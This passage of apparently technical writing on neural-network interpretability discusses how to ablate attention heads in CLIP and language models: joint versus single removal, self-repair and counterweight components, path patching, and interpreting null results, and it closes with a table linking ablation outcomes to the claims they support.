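Removing either head by itself leaves the answer wrong, so neither appears to matter from accuracy alone, but the margins show that both do. This is a good reason to measure margins before ablating heads, and to remove all heads with the same label, such as the colour heads, together as well as one by one.

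Kousar and Zia found a strong effect of this kind in MambaVision-T. Removing all six attention blocks at once caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the total lost when each block was removed alone. As a control, shifts of the same size, shuffled the same way within each stage of the model so that they still added up, caused a loss of 7.8 points. The blocks therefore carried information together that removing single blocks did not reveal.

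Removing one component can also change the effect of others. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that knocking out one attention layer of a language model increased another layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the rest of the model partly compensates when a single head is removed, even one in the last layer.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components do not switch on after the damage but were pulling the other way all along. They describe a component's contribution as

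E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the signal from an earlier component is gone. If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.6, the contribution changes from −0.4 to +0.2. If the earlier component supplied 1.0, removing it then costs only 0.4 in total. In four language models, 68 of the 81 components they tested had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative γ. Whether CLIP's heads have counterweights is unknown, although Gandelsman and colleagues' results with neurons point to some compensation inside CLIP.

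The usual ablation of a head's direct effect avoids this complication, but it misses any effect the head has through later layers. A colour head in layer 21 might cause a head in layer 22 to attend to a yellow bill, while adding little information about the bill directly to the output. Removing its direct contribution would then barely change the output.

One remedy is to ablate the head while the model runs and compare the two results. Another is path patching, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which replaces a component's output with its output on a different input, but only along chosen paths through the model. The results of the two kinds of ablation should differ less for heads in the last layer, since no attention layer follows them.

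Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there is none. Kousar and Zia accepted "no difference" only if the whole 90% interval lay within 0.10 points of zero. On CUB's test set, if 50 predictions became wrong and 50 became right, the interval would be about 0.3 points either way. That interval would rule out a large average effect, but not a large effect on a few species.

### Outcomes and the claims they support

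| Result on the fine-grained dataset | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| Removing the head costs more than removing random heads, mainly on the pairs its label predicts, and does so again on held-out photographs | The head supplies the labelled property, and CLIP uses it to tell these classes apart |
| Removing it costs more than removing random heads, but equally on all pairs | The head matters for the task; its label remains unconfirmed |
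| Removing it costs about as much as removing random heads | The loss is no evidence for a special role |
| Accuracy rises more than with random heads, mainly where the labelled cue contradicts the class | The head carries a misleading cue, and removing it helps on data with similar contradictions |
| Accuracy rises without such a pattern | The head's output does harm on these data, for unknown reasons |
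| One class gains about what a similar class loses | The head shifts answers between the two classes; removing it is not an overall improvement |
| The head adds to the margins, but removing it leaves accuracy unchanged | The head contributes evidence, but CLIP's answers do not depend on it alone |
| Only removing all heads with the label has an effect, and random groups of the same size have less | The heads carry the property together, and no single one is necessary |
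| Removing the direct effect changes nothing, but ablating the head in the running model does | The head acts through later layers |
| No effect, with a narrow interval | Any average effect of that removal is smaller than the interval allows |
| No effect, with a wide interval | None, because the test is too small |
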